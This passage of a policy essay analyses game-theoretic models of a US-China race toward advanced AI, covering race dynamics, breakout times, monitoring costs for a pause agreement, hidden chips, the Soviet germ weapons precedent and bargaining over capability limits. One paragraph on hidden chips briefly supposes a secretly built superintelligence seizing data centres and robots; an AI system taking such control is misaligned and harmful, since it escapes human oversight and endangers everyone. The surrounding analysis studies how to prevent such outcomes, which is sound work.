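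Less enmity makes the race safer, and in most cases so does having fewer teams. More surprisingly, the race can be more dangerous when every team knows every team's ability. The leading team then sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, so a team half a point ahead of a bitter rival (an enmity of 1) runs a 50% risk of disaster. If it didn't know how close the rival was, it would have less reason to cut corners.

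*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close may enter a race to the bottom on safety. By that reasoning, the 2026 evidence that Chinese models were only months behind American ones was dangerous. But a mutual halt depends on a different kind of information, which is whether a rival is keeping the agreement. Information about how capable the rival is can encourage corner-cutting in a race that is already under way.

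The model doesn't show whether a race will happen. Its teams can't stop racing, and the most hostile ones consider a disaster no worse than losing.

### Preemption, trust, subversion and harmony

In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a disaster can be much worse than defeat, even for bitter rivals. The result depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The harm from lost control is measured relative to the benefit of a safe victory, so a value of 3 means that a disaster is three times as bad as a safe victory is good. Uncertainty about the technology determines how much a lead matters. When uncertainty is low, even a small lead makes victory very likely.

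Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. This figure is a judgement between forecasts of extinction, which often centre on about 5%, and an older survey that gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Their formulas also use the 15% to determine how much speed a state gains by racing, although real shortcuts could be fast and fairly safe, or slow and dangerous.

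They find four possible situations. In Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster. In Trust, the outcome is stable if both race or if both pause, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, disaster would be so bad that both pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the other races because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

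The formulas in their appendix can be applied to two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a loss of 3 from a disaster. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.50. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but its victory is worth only 0.40 on average, because the 85% chance of staying in control adds 0.85 and the 15% chance of a disaster subtracts 0.45. Racing alone is therefore worth 82% of 0.40, or 0.33, compared with 0.50 if both pause.

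| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

This is the Trust situation. If the cost were 1 instead of 3, racing alone would be worth 0.57, more than the 0.50 from a mutual pause, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The next table shows the boundaries in this example and how they move when one quantity changes.

| Case | Both race if the cost is | In between | Both pause if the cost is |
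|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, as above | below 1.59 | Trust | above 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | below 0.81 | Trust | above 5.91 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | below 0.76 | Trust | above 2.16 |
| Capability gap of 0.2 | below 1.35 | Subversion | above 3.56 |

Restraint is easier when the winner gains less. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the assumption that winning would be decisive, so its objection is important even for people who accept the rest of the model. Restraint is also easier when nobody can be confident that sprinting would bring victory.

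A lead can make mutual restraint easier or harder, depending on the cost. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. At a cost of 3, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the state behind races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Two equal states could solve their problem by reassuring each other, but reassurance would not stop the state behind, because it already knows the leader will pause. Above a cost of 3.56, the lead helps because both states pause without needing to trust each other. Equal states would still need that trust up to a cost of 8.86.

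A "pause" in this model means development with maximum safety. One state still wins when both pause, and a state that pauses alone keeps an 18% chance of beating its racing rival. The first row therefore doesn't show that a country should halt development while the other races, even if extinction is at least ten times as bad as victory is good. If a state that paused alone could not win, and a mutual pause was still worth 0.50 to each side, mutual restraint would be stable whenever extinction was more than 2.33 times as bad as victory is good. Pausing alone would not be justified however bad extinction was. The model therefore supports a mutual halt much more strongly than it supports one country halting first.

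Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter, polls, the AI safety summit Britain hosted that year and the government safety institutes that followed. But the two governments' perceptions matter most, and Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

### What changes if the choice repeats

Governments can revise their decisions repeatedly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine both a single choice and a repeated one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the report, each country can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If either accelerates, both bear the expected harm from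 a disaster.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then gains it 24 points (30% of the 80-point difference), before subtracting the shared harm from acceleration. If that harm is 10 points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is 40 points, both accelerating is still stable, but so is both keeping to the baseline pace.

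Repetition can make restraint the better choice in the first case. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, leaving aside any profits earned in the meantime. A country that cheats gets a one-round head start, worth 10% of 24, or 2.4 points. After that both countries race and each loses 10 points, so cheating leaves the cheater worse off. If the chance were 50% a round, the head start would be worth 12 points and cheating would be the better choice. The gain and the loss are equal at a chance of about 42%.

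An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. It becomes easier to keep if countries can detect cheating quickly, because each round lasts only until the other side notices and responds. Extra profits from accelerating would make cheating more tempting.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also a RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In Root's first model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Root finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time. The two RAND papers disagree about whether repetition helps, but both find that cooperation becomes easier when the shared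 danger is greater.

### Why both sides may race when neither wants to

Both sides in a stag hunt can still end up racing if neither trusts the other enough to hold back. In the first pair of tables, which use a 20% risk of losing control, if B races, A gets −36 by holding back and −24 by racing. If B holds back, A gets −12 by racing and 0 by holding back. Either mistake loses A 12 points, so A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

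| Risk of losing control | Confidence A needs that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 14% |

At a 10% risk, restraint is already a stable outcome, but before trying it A would have to be 93% sure that B would do the same, and few governments have ever been that sure of a rival's intentions. This is another reason why a risk large enough to make a halt desirable may be too small to bring one about. A greater fear of losing also raises the confidence A needs. If losing were worth −40 instead of −20, the confidence needed at a 20% risk would rise from 50% to about 63%.

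In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same problem when rivals can adjust their speed at every moment. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading company's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster would end both companies' profits. The companies always race if the risk is low enough and they care little enough about the distant future. At intermediate risks, racing and pacing are both stable. At high risks, racing without limit is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

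In one of the paper's intermediate examples, if a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profits. It would earn 0.345 by racing throughout, so it doesn't slow down. If the two started level and slowed down together, the paper's formulas give each of them 0.40. Slowing down alone would lose the leader very little, but it has no reason to do so unless it expects the rival to respond.

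In Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies, faster safety research and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain. But if safety research is already far behind, the leader never stops racing, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued. Restraint may therefore have to begin before the gap becomes large. Pacing is also harder to sustain if rivals can hide their progress, both in this model and in Gan's model of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

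### When only one side believes in the danger

In the models so far, both sides have the same view of the risk, but nobody can measure it. This uncertainty isn't in itself a reason to race. A government that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30% faces an average risk of 16%, which is above the 9% threshold in the first example. But uncertainty makes it easy for two governments to draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

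Suppose A believes the risk of losing control is 20% and B believes there is no risk. The next table gives each country's payoff as that country sees it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −36, 10 |
| A races | −12, −20 | −24, −5 |

B races whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, even though it expects a result of −24 and would much prefer a mutual halt. A can't get B to halt by proving its own good intentions, because B would welcome A's restraint and race anyway. A would have to persuade B that the risk is above 9%, or change B's payoffs with threats or rewards.

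Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where too much unsafe activity threatens everyone's survival, but nobody knows the threshold. The players may value winning differently, but they all end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would behave much like that player.

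Two governments can also end up racing when both believe in the danger. If each privately puts the risk at 20% but thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is a sceptic, each expects the other to race and so races too. Trump's public dismissal of the danger could therefore do harm even if some of his officials disagreed with him, because it would give Beijing less reason to expect restraint from Washington.

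Sarah Kreps rejects a more basic assumption of these models, that moving faster is the dangerous choice. In her paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If that benefit outweighed all the dangers of haste, both countries would race and neither would regret it. Abraham and colleagues consider it implausible that unsafe acceleration would benefit everyone on balance, and after the incidents of 2026 it is hard to disagree.

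### More players, at home and abroad

Researchers disagree about whether adding more countries makes a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger, but Polborn finds that extra competitors make everyone less reckless and that most of the danger comes from having any competitor at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. For now, the two-country models are a reasonable simplification because developers outside the United States and China are well behind.

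Treating each country as a single player is harder to justify. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party also has to win an election every four years, which can favour short-term choices over the national interest. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, each with different incentives.

These differences can change which move is best. In the second table, a country that valued victory at 10 preferred a mutual halt to racing alone when the risk was 20%. Suppose instead that a company's leaders made the decision, and that they valued victory at 30 because it would bring them fame and wealth as well as national security. Racing alone would then be worth 4 to them, since an 80% chance of 30 adds 24 points and the 20% chance of disaster subtracts 20. They would race even if they were certain their rival had stopped, unless the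 risk exceeded 23%. A mutual halt can therefore be in both countries' interests but against the interests of the people building the AI.

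## Could a cheater win before the other side responds?

Vice President JD Vance has said he doesn't know whether the United States would pause AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes his answer as an example of the old diplomatic problem of knowing whether a rival will keep its word. But cheating does serious harm only if it gives the cheater a decisive advantage before the other country finds out and responds.

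Nuclear inspectors measure this danger by a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They visit often enough to notice a violation before that time has passed. Negotiators designed the 2015 agreement with Iran to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. As Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, nobody can calculate a breakout time for AI with similar confidence, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the link between compute and performance is uncertain.

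### How long would the follower need?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop capability research but continue safety research, and either could secretly resume capability research. The model's numbers are illustrative assumptions or results derived from them, not estimates of what China or the United States could do.

The follower begins six months behind and progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to copy.

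Suppose, for example, that the leader is 100 points ahead and the follower is gaining 16.7 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. The follower's own research supplies 3.4 of those points and diffusion the other 13.3. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower is still 31 points behind after six months and needs another six to catch up. The total is 12 months, twice the original lead.

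Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

### Why the response window shrinks

The time the leader has to discover a breach is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If the leader discovers the breach within that period, it can resume while still ahead.

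The window gets shorter during a pause even if both countries obey the rules. Factories keep making chips, so a secret project that begins later has more computing power from the start. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that doubling research speed takes four times as much compute. On those assumptions, potential research speed doubles every year while the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It falls more slowly than research speeds up because extra chips don't help the follower copy.

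Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year into it. A long agreement needs either inspections that get faster or an end date before a cheater could catch up.

Alternatively, the two countries could stop adding chips. If compute stayed constant in this model, the window would not shrink. It would also start somewhat longer than 12 months, because the 12-month figure assumes that the follower's compute keeps growing while it catches up. This supports Davidson's preference for restricting new data centres first, and it raises a problem for Plan A, which would let computing power grow enormously and then pause for about five years.

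### How much monitoring is enough?

Under Gan's rule, an agreement can last only if monitoring is good enough to make cheating a bad bet and costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

In the main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1.0, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If the other country discovers the breach in time, it restarts development and the cheater ends up in a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will give up more than 1.5 for monitoring.

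As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of finding a breach in time, so inspections cost more.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Cost at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.90 |

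The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause in Gan's example would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would sign.

Slow reactions also shorten the agreement. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. An agreement lasts longer if it also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

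A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to one in ten, even at the start of the pause, would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either side. Governments that also want protection from a reckless rival would need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes.

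The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable in the main example because a country does better by joining a race than by waiting while its rival pulls ahead. But that example puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%, whereas Gan's simulations of AI development put it at 80%. At 80%, the honest country would rather let the cheater continue than join the race and make a catastrophe even more likely. Cheating would therefore go unpunished even if discovered, and no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. In this case, cooperation works only between month 6.1 and month 10.4.

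Gan also tries a milder case, in which full-speed development carries a 25% risk. The threat is then believable from the start, but the pause prevents so little harm that at the original price neither country would pay for inspections beyond the first few days. The figure of 18.9 months is thus one of the more hopeful results in the paper. Several other models find that greater shared danger makes cooperation easier. The high-risk case complicates that finding, because greater danger makes both countries want an agreement more but can leave them less willing to enforce one.

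### Evenly matched rivals

The more alike the two countries are, the less time each has to respond if the other cheats. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could never start at the original price of monitoring, but it could at half that price.

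On its own, the follower in Gan's main example does research as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute, whereas Parrack's estimate implies that China has about 11% of America's. If Chinese researchers used that compute as productively as Americans use theirs, their own research would go about a third as fast. By Gan's figures, cooperation would then end between month 2.5 and month 8. Export controls that kept Chinese compute low would lengthen the window, as would better security against copying. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

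If the two countries are level in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether that lead matters depends on its size. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement can last at Gan's original price. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

Even a follower that overtakes the leader may not win. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't notice for the whole 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and, less than four months later, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

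Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. It might be if, for example, the follower used it to disable the leader's data centres with a cyberattack. But if a lead of some months can't be turned into a permanent advantage, Americans have much less reason to fear a Chinese breakout, and the greater danger is that the United States, with its larger resources, breaks out first.

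### What could hidden chips do?

Gan's cheater secretly runs its normal research programme with all its usual compute. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch nearly every data centre, so a cheater would have to rely on hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and devoted them to the most dangerous military AI it could build, it would take "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

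The 1.5% figure looks closer to a bad case than to a best guess. A reader discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the scenario's estimate that, if a Chinese effort begins a year before the deal, there is an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. The members of the AI Futures Project disagreed among themselves about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

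Gan's assumption about how compute affects speed allows a rough check on the decade. In the scenario, the equivalent of about 100 million H100s is doing AI research at the start of 2029. A secret project with 1.5 million would have about one sixty-seventh as much compute and would go about an eighth as fast. Gan supposes that getting from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses all human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, so it would take the secret project about 12 years. The secret project's chips would also wear out, while the open programmes kept adding new ones.

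If inspections of the known sites work, a cheater would need years instead of months. The months in Gan's model still apply if a country can deceive the inspectors at a declared site, or if it expels them and races openly. In the second case, the other side would know immediately and have all of those months to respond.

Hidden chips could become much more dangerous if the deal starts late or if algorithms become far more efficient. In the same discussion, one of Plan A's defenders says that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had already automated programming, because the cheater could run those AI systems on its hidden chips. Beginning a year earlier would be much safer. Far more efficient algorithms would let a small stock of chips do the work of a large one, which is partly why Plan A slows research on algorithms.

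Hidden chips may also matter more under a complete halt than under a rising ceiling. Replying to a proposal to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more compute, but might eventually be enough to take the lead if the rest of the world had stopped. The proposal's author answered that a secretly built superintelligence would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could seize data centres and robots that a halted world would never have built. The first argument concerns how easily a small project could get ahead, and the second concerns the resources it could use once it did.

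### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The secret Soviet germ weapons programme is the strongest historical evidence against expecting to discover cheating quickly. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, but let members complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons.

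The United States had reason for suspicion fairly early. In 1980 it publicly questioned the Soviet government about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk the year before, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat was to blame plausible, and the dispute lasted over a decade. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been running for about 15 years.

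Even then the response was slow. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they didn't want to weaken. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts concealed the purpose of the work. Russia admitted the programme the following year.

Germ weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, so the other side had, in effect, unlimited time to respond. If the response window had been 6 to 12 months, 15 years of concealment would have been more than enough to win. It would even have been long enough for Plan A's hidden project, which takes a little over a decade.

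The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers, whom Scher rates among the best ways to find secret AI projects. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, yet about 15 years passed before one of its senior scientists reached the West and described it. An AI project that had automated its own research might need only a few hundred people, though large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories.

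The lack of inspections also left the Soviet side unsure about American compliance. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed that the United States was running a secret programme of its own, and changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. The United States had given up its germ weapons but had no accepted way to prove it.

A government that finds a breach may still be slow to respond. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because officials want to protect the negotiations. In a later case that supports this, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but didn't withdraw from the treaty until 2019. In Gan's main example, a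 delay of even two months makes cooperation end eight months earlier. An AI agreement would therefore need to settle responses in advance, so that officials didn't have to start debating them once inspectors reported a breach.

### When proof of compliance is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for inspection is the main reason rivals rarely limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security.

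Suppose a country has ten secret bases. Its rival would need to see six of them to be confident that the country was keeping an agreement, but could destroy the country's forces in a surprise attack if it knew the location of more than four. No number of inspections satisfies both sides, even if both would prefer to disarm. Coe and Vaynman find that the same problem arises whether one side or both can build weapons.

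Iraq's experience in the 1990s gave other governments good reason to worry that inspections could help an adversary spy on them and attack them. American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the units that protected him.

The dilemma is severe for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that cooperation is hardest when those uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then have to examine many things closely, most of them unrelated to weapons. AI fits this description well. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace on the chip that performed it. To find out what a data centre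 has been doing, they may need to see the models, methods and customer data that its owner most wants to protect.

Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk that inspectors learn secrets from their visits. Including that risk would probably shorten the agreement, partly because inspections would be less acceptable. In addition, if Chinese inspectors learned American methods, diffusion would speed up and China would catch up sooner, so the inspections would shorten the window they were meant to protect.

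Plan A accepts the problem, since much of what inspections might expose would already be public or deliberately vulnerable. This is consistent, but it requires governments to give up the protection that, according to Coe and Vaynman, they have usually insisted on keeping.

Engineers are working on a less drastic answer, a way to prove a narrow claim and reveal nothing else. For instance, a data centre might prove that it was serving customers and not training a model, without disclosing the model or the customers' data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot of such a system running on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this hardware, so it has an interest in its success, and a pilot on one rack is far from a system that two hostile governments would trust. But Gan's results suggest that even partial success would be valuable,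 since halving the cost of monitoring adds at least a year to the agreement.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and build chips that block prohibited computations and disable themselves if tampered with. Such chips would stop a breach instead of reporting it, so a slow response would matter much less. They would not affect older chips that a country had already hidden, which is a reason to install the new ones well before any pause begins.

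## Would the country that is behind agree?

Even if inspectors could detect cheating in time, the United States and China would first have to agree on a limit, and almost any limit favours one of them. A freeze keeps the leader ahead, while a ceiling that lets the follower catch up removes that lead.

### A freeze, a common ceiling and an equal slowdown

Suppose China is six months behind, would need a year to catch up if American companies stopped, and signs a two-year agreement. The table measures progress in months at today's speed.

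| Terms | Gap after two years | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 6 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both stop where they are | 6 months | 24 months of progress | 24 months of progress and the chance to catch up |
| Common ceiling at today's American level | None | 24 months of progress and its lead | 18 months of progress |
| Both halve their research | 3 to 6 months | 12 months of progress and up to half its lead | 9 to 12 months of progress |

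The equal slowdown may not be neutral. If China's progress really halves, the six months of work separating it from the United States would take a year, so China would reach each American level 12 months late instead of six. But a rule would probably limit each country's own research, and Chinese companies also advance by copying American ones. If copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, as Gan's model assumes, the gap would shrink towards three months of work, because American companies would add to it half as fast. The rules on copying could therefore matter as much as the size of the cut.

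Americans who dislike a common ceiling worry about what happens if it fails. Davidson points out in Forethought that even if both countries then lost the data centres they had built under Plan A, China would keep the published algorithms and most likely the latest chip technology. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects shared rules to burden America more, because in its view China takes the benefits of trade agreements and avoids their enforcement.

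In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that the fear of China winning if America paces itself rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when the United States led in long-range missiles but many Americans believed the Soviet Union did. If Vagle is right, Washington can safely concede more than it thinks.

### What would each side settle for?

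Each country will compare an offer with what it expects from racing. Suppose both care only about ending up ahead, and count a disaster as no better than defeat. Suppose also that a race has a 20% risk of disaster, and that America has an 80% chance of winning if it ends safely. America's overall chance of winning is then 64% and China's is 16%. An agreement that removed the risk of disaster would raise their combined chance from 80% to 100%. China should accept any terms that give it at least a 16% chance of ending up ahead, and America should accept any that leave it at least 64%, so both should accept an agreement that gives China between 16% and 36%.

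| Situation | Least China would accept | Most America would offer |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16% | 36% |
| Risk of disaster is 40% | 12% | 52% |
| America's chance of winning rises to 90% | 8% | 28% |
| China thinks a safe race would be even, America still thinks 80% | 40% | 36% |

In the first three rows, some terms would satisfy both countries, and the range of those terms is exactly as wide as the risk of disaster. A permanent freeze would give China almost no chance of ending up ahead, so China would refuse it. Parity would give China a 50% chance, which America would accept only in the second row, where it fears disaster more. In the last row, no terms satisfy both countries, even though both fear a disaster, because their estimates of their own chances of winning a race that avoids disaster add up to more than 100%. The narrowing gap between their models makes this kind of disagreement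 about who would win more likely.

This arithmetic supports the idea that an enforced tie suits the losing side, because a country with a 16% chance of winning gains a great deal from an even chance. According to Friedman, Plan A's FAQ suggests that Chinese leaders don't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence but will change their position once they see the stakes. He objects that they might fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors. He argues that the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security and uses AI to strengthen the state at home.

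Friedman's objection is strong because the model accounts only for who ends up ahead. If foreign inspections threatened the party's hold on power, a tie could be worse for its leaders than second place without inspectors. They would then want a deal with light inspections, which Americans would find hard to trust.

### What Beijing has said

From Beijing's side, the proposals in Amodei's September essay amount to a request to slow down and fall further behind. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also proposed tighter chip controls, which he expected to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). In its policy paper, Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

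The Chinese commerce ministry issued its best-known statement on the subject on 9 September, in answer to a warning from American security agencies about distillation. Stan reported it as a reply to Amodei, but it came out three days before his essay. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the spokesperson accuses Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power" so that only America can win. The ministry calls distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and promises countermeasures if Washington uses it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But it also offers talks on AI risks, based on equality and mutual benefit.

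China's foreign ministry replied to the essay on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The article also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America restricted China's access to computing power at the same time.

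Chinese commentators made the same point more bluntly. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. The newspaper chose these commentators, so their views are weak evidence of the range of Chinese opinion, but Xiang's complaint is accurate.

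Chinese officials have said much less about limits on frontier AI itself. The day after Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said, when asked about AI, that it was not the exclusive domain of major countries, as reported in Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre that has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019, wants the two countries to advance AI's development and governance together. None of these statements accepts or rules out a capability ceiling.

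A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster stated the clearest conditions. It said that before any substantive talks, Washington must prove that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The United States could go some way towards meeting this demand for equal treatment through regulation, without giving up any of its lead.

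Chinese strategists also have a historical reason for caution. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but the remark suggests that Americans who propose the Cold War as a model may be asking China to take the role of the side that lost.

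### Parity backed by a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington has to offer a mutual one. They say that to persuade China to accept, the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling, which means deliberately slowing China's AI progress. The United States would then forgo throttling in exchange for pacing.

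The proposal improves on Amodei's by having America promise to ease its restrictions on China's chips in return for restraint, which gives China a reason to accept. China would gain nothing by holding back if the restrictions stayed in place whatever it did.

But a stronger threat would also reduce what America is willing to offer. In the bargaining example, throttling that raised America's chance of winning from 80% to 90% would make China willing to settle for 8% instead of 16%. It would also lower the most America would offer from 36% to 28%, which is further from parity. A president who can hold China back effectively may see no reason to give it an equal place. To agree, China would have to believe both that America could throttle it and that America would willingly stop.

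Offering China parity in return for a lasting agreement makes more sense if Washington greatly fears a disaster, or if it could hold China back for only a limited time. The Trump administration would have to change its mind about the danger before it made such an offer.

### Are chip controls leverage or an obstacle?

Chips are the obvious thing to restrict. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best domestic ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of the American-designed chips. China had plenty of electricity, having added over ten times as much generating capacity as America in 2024, so chips were its main shortage. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "face up to the gap" in key technologies.

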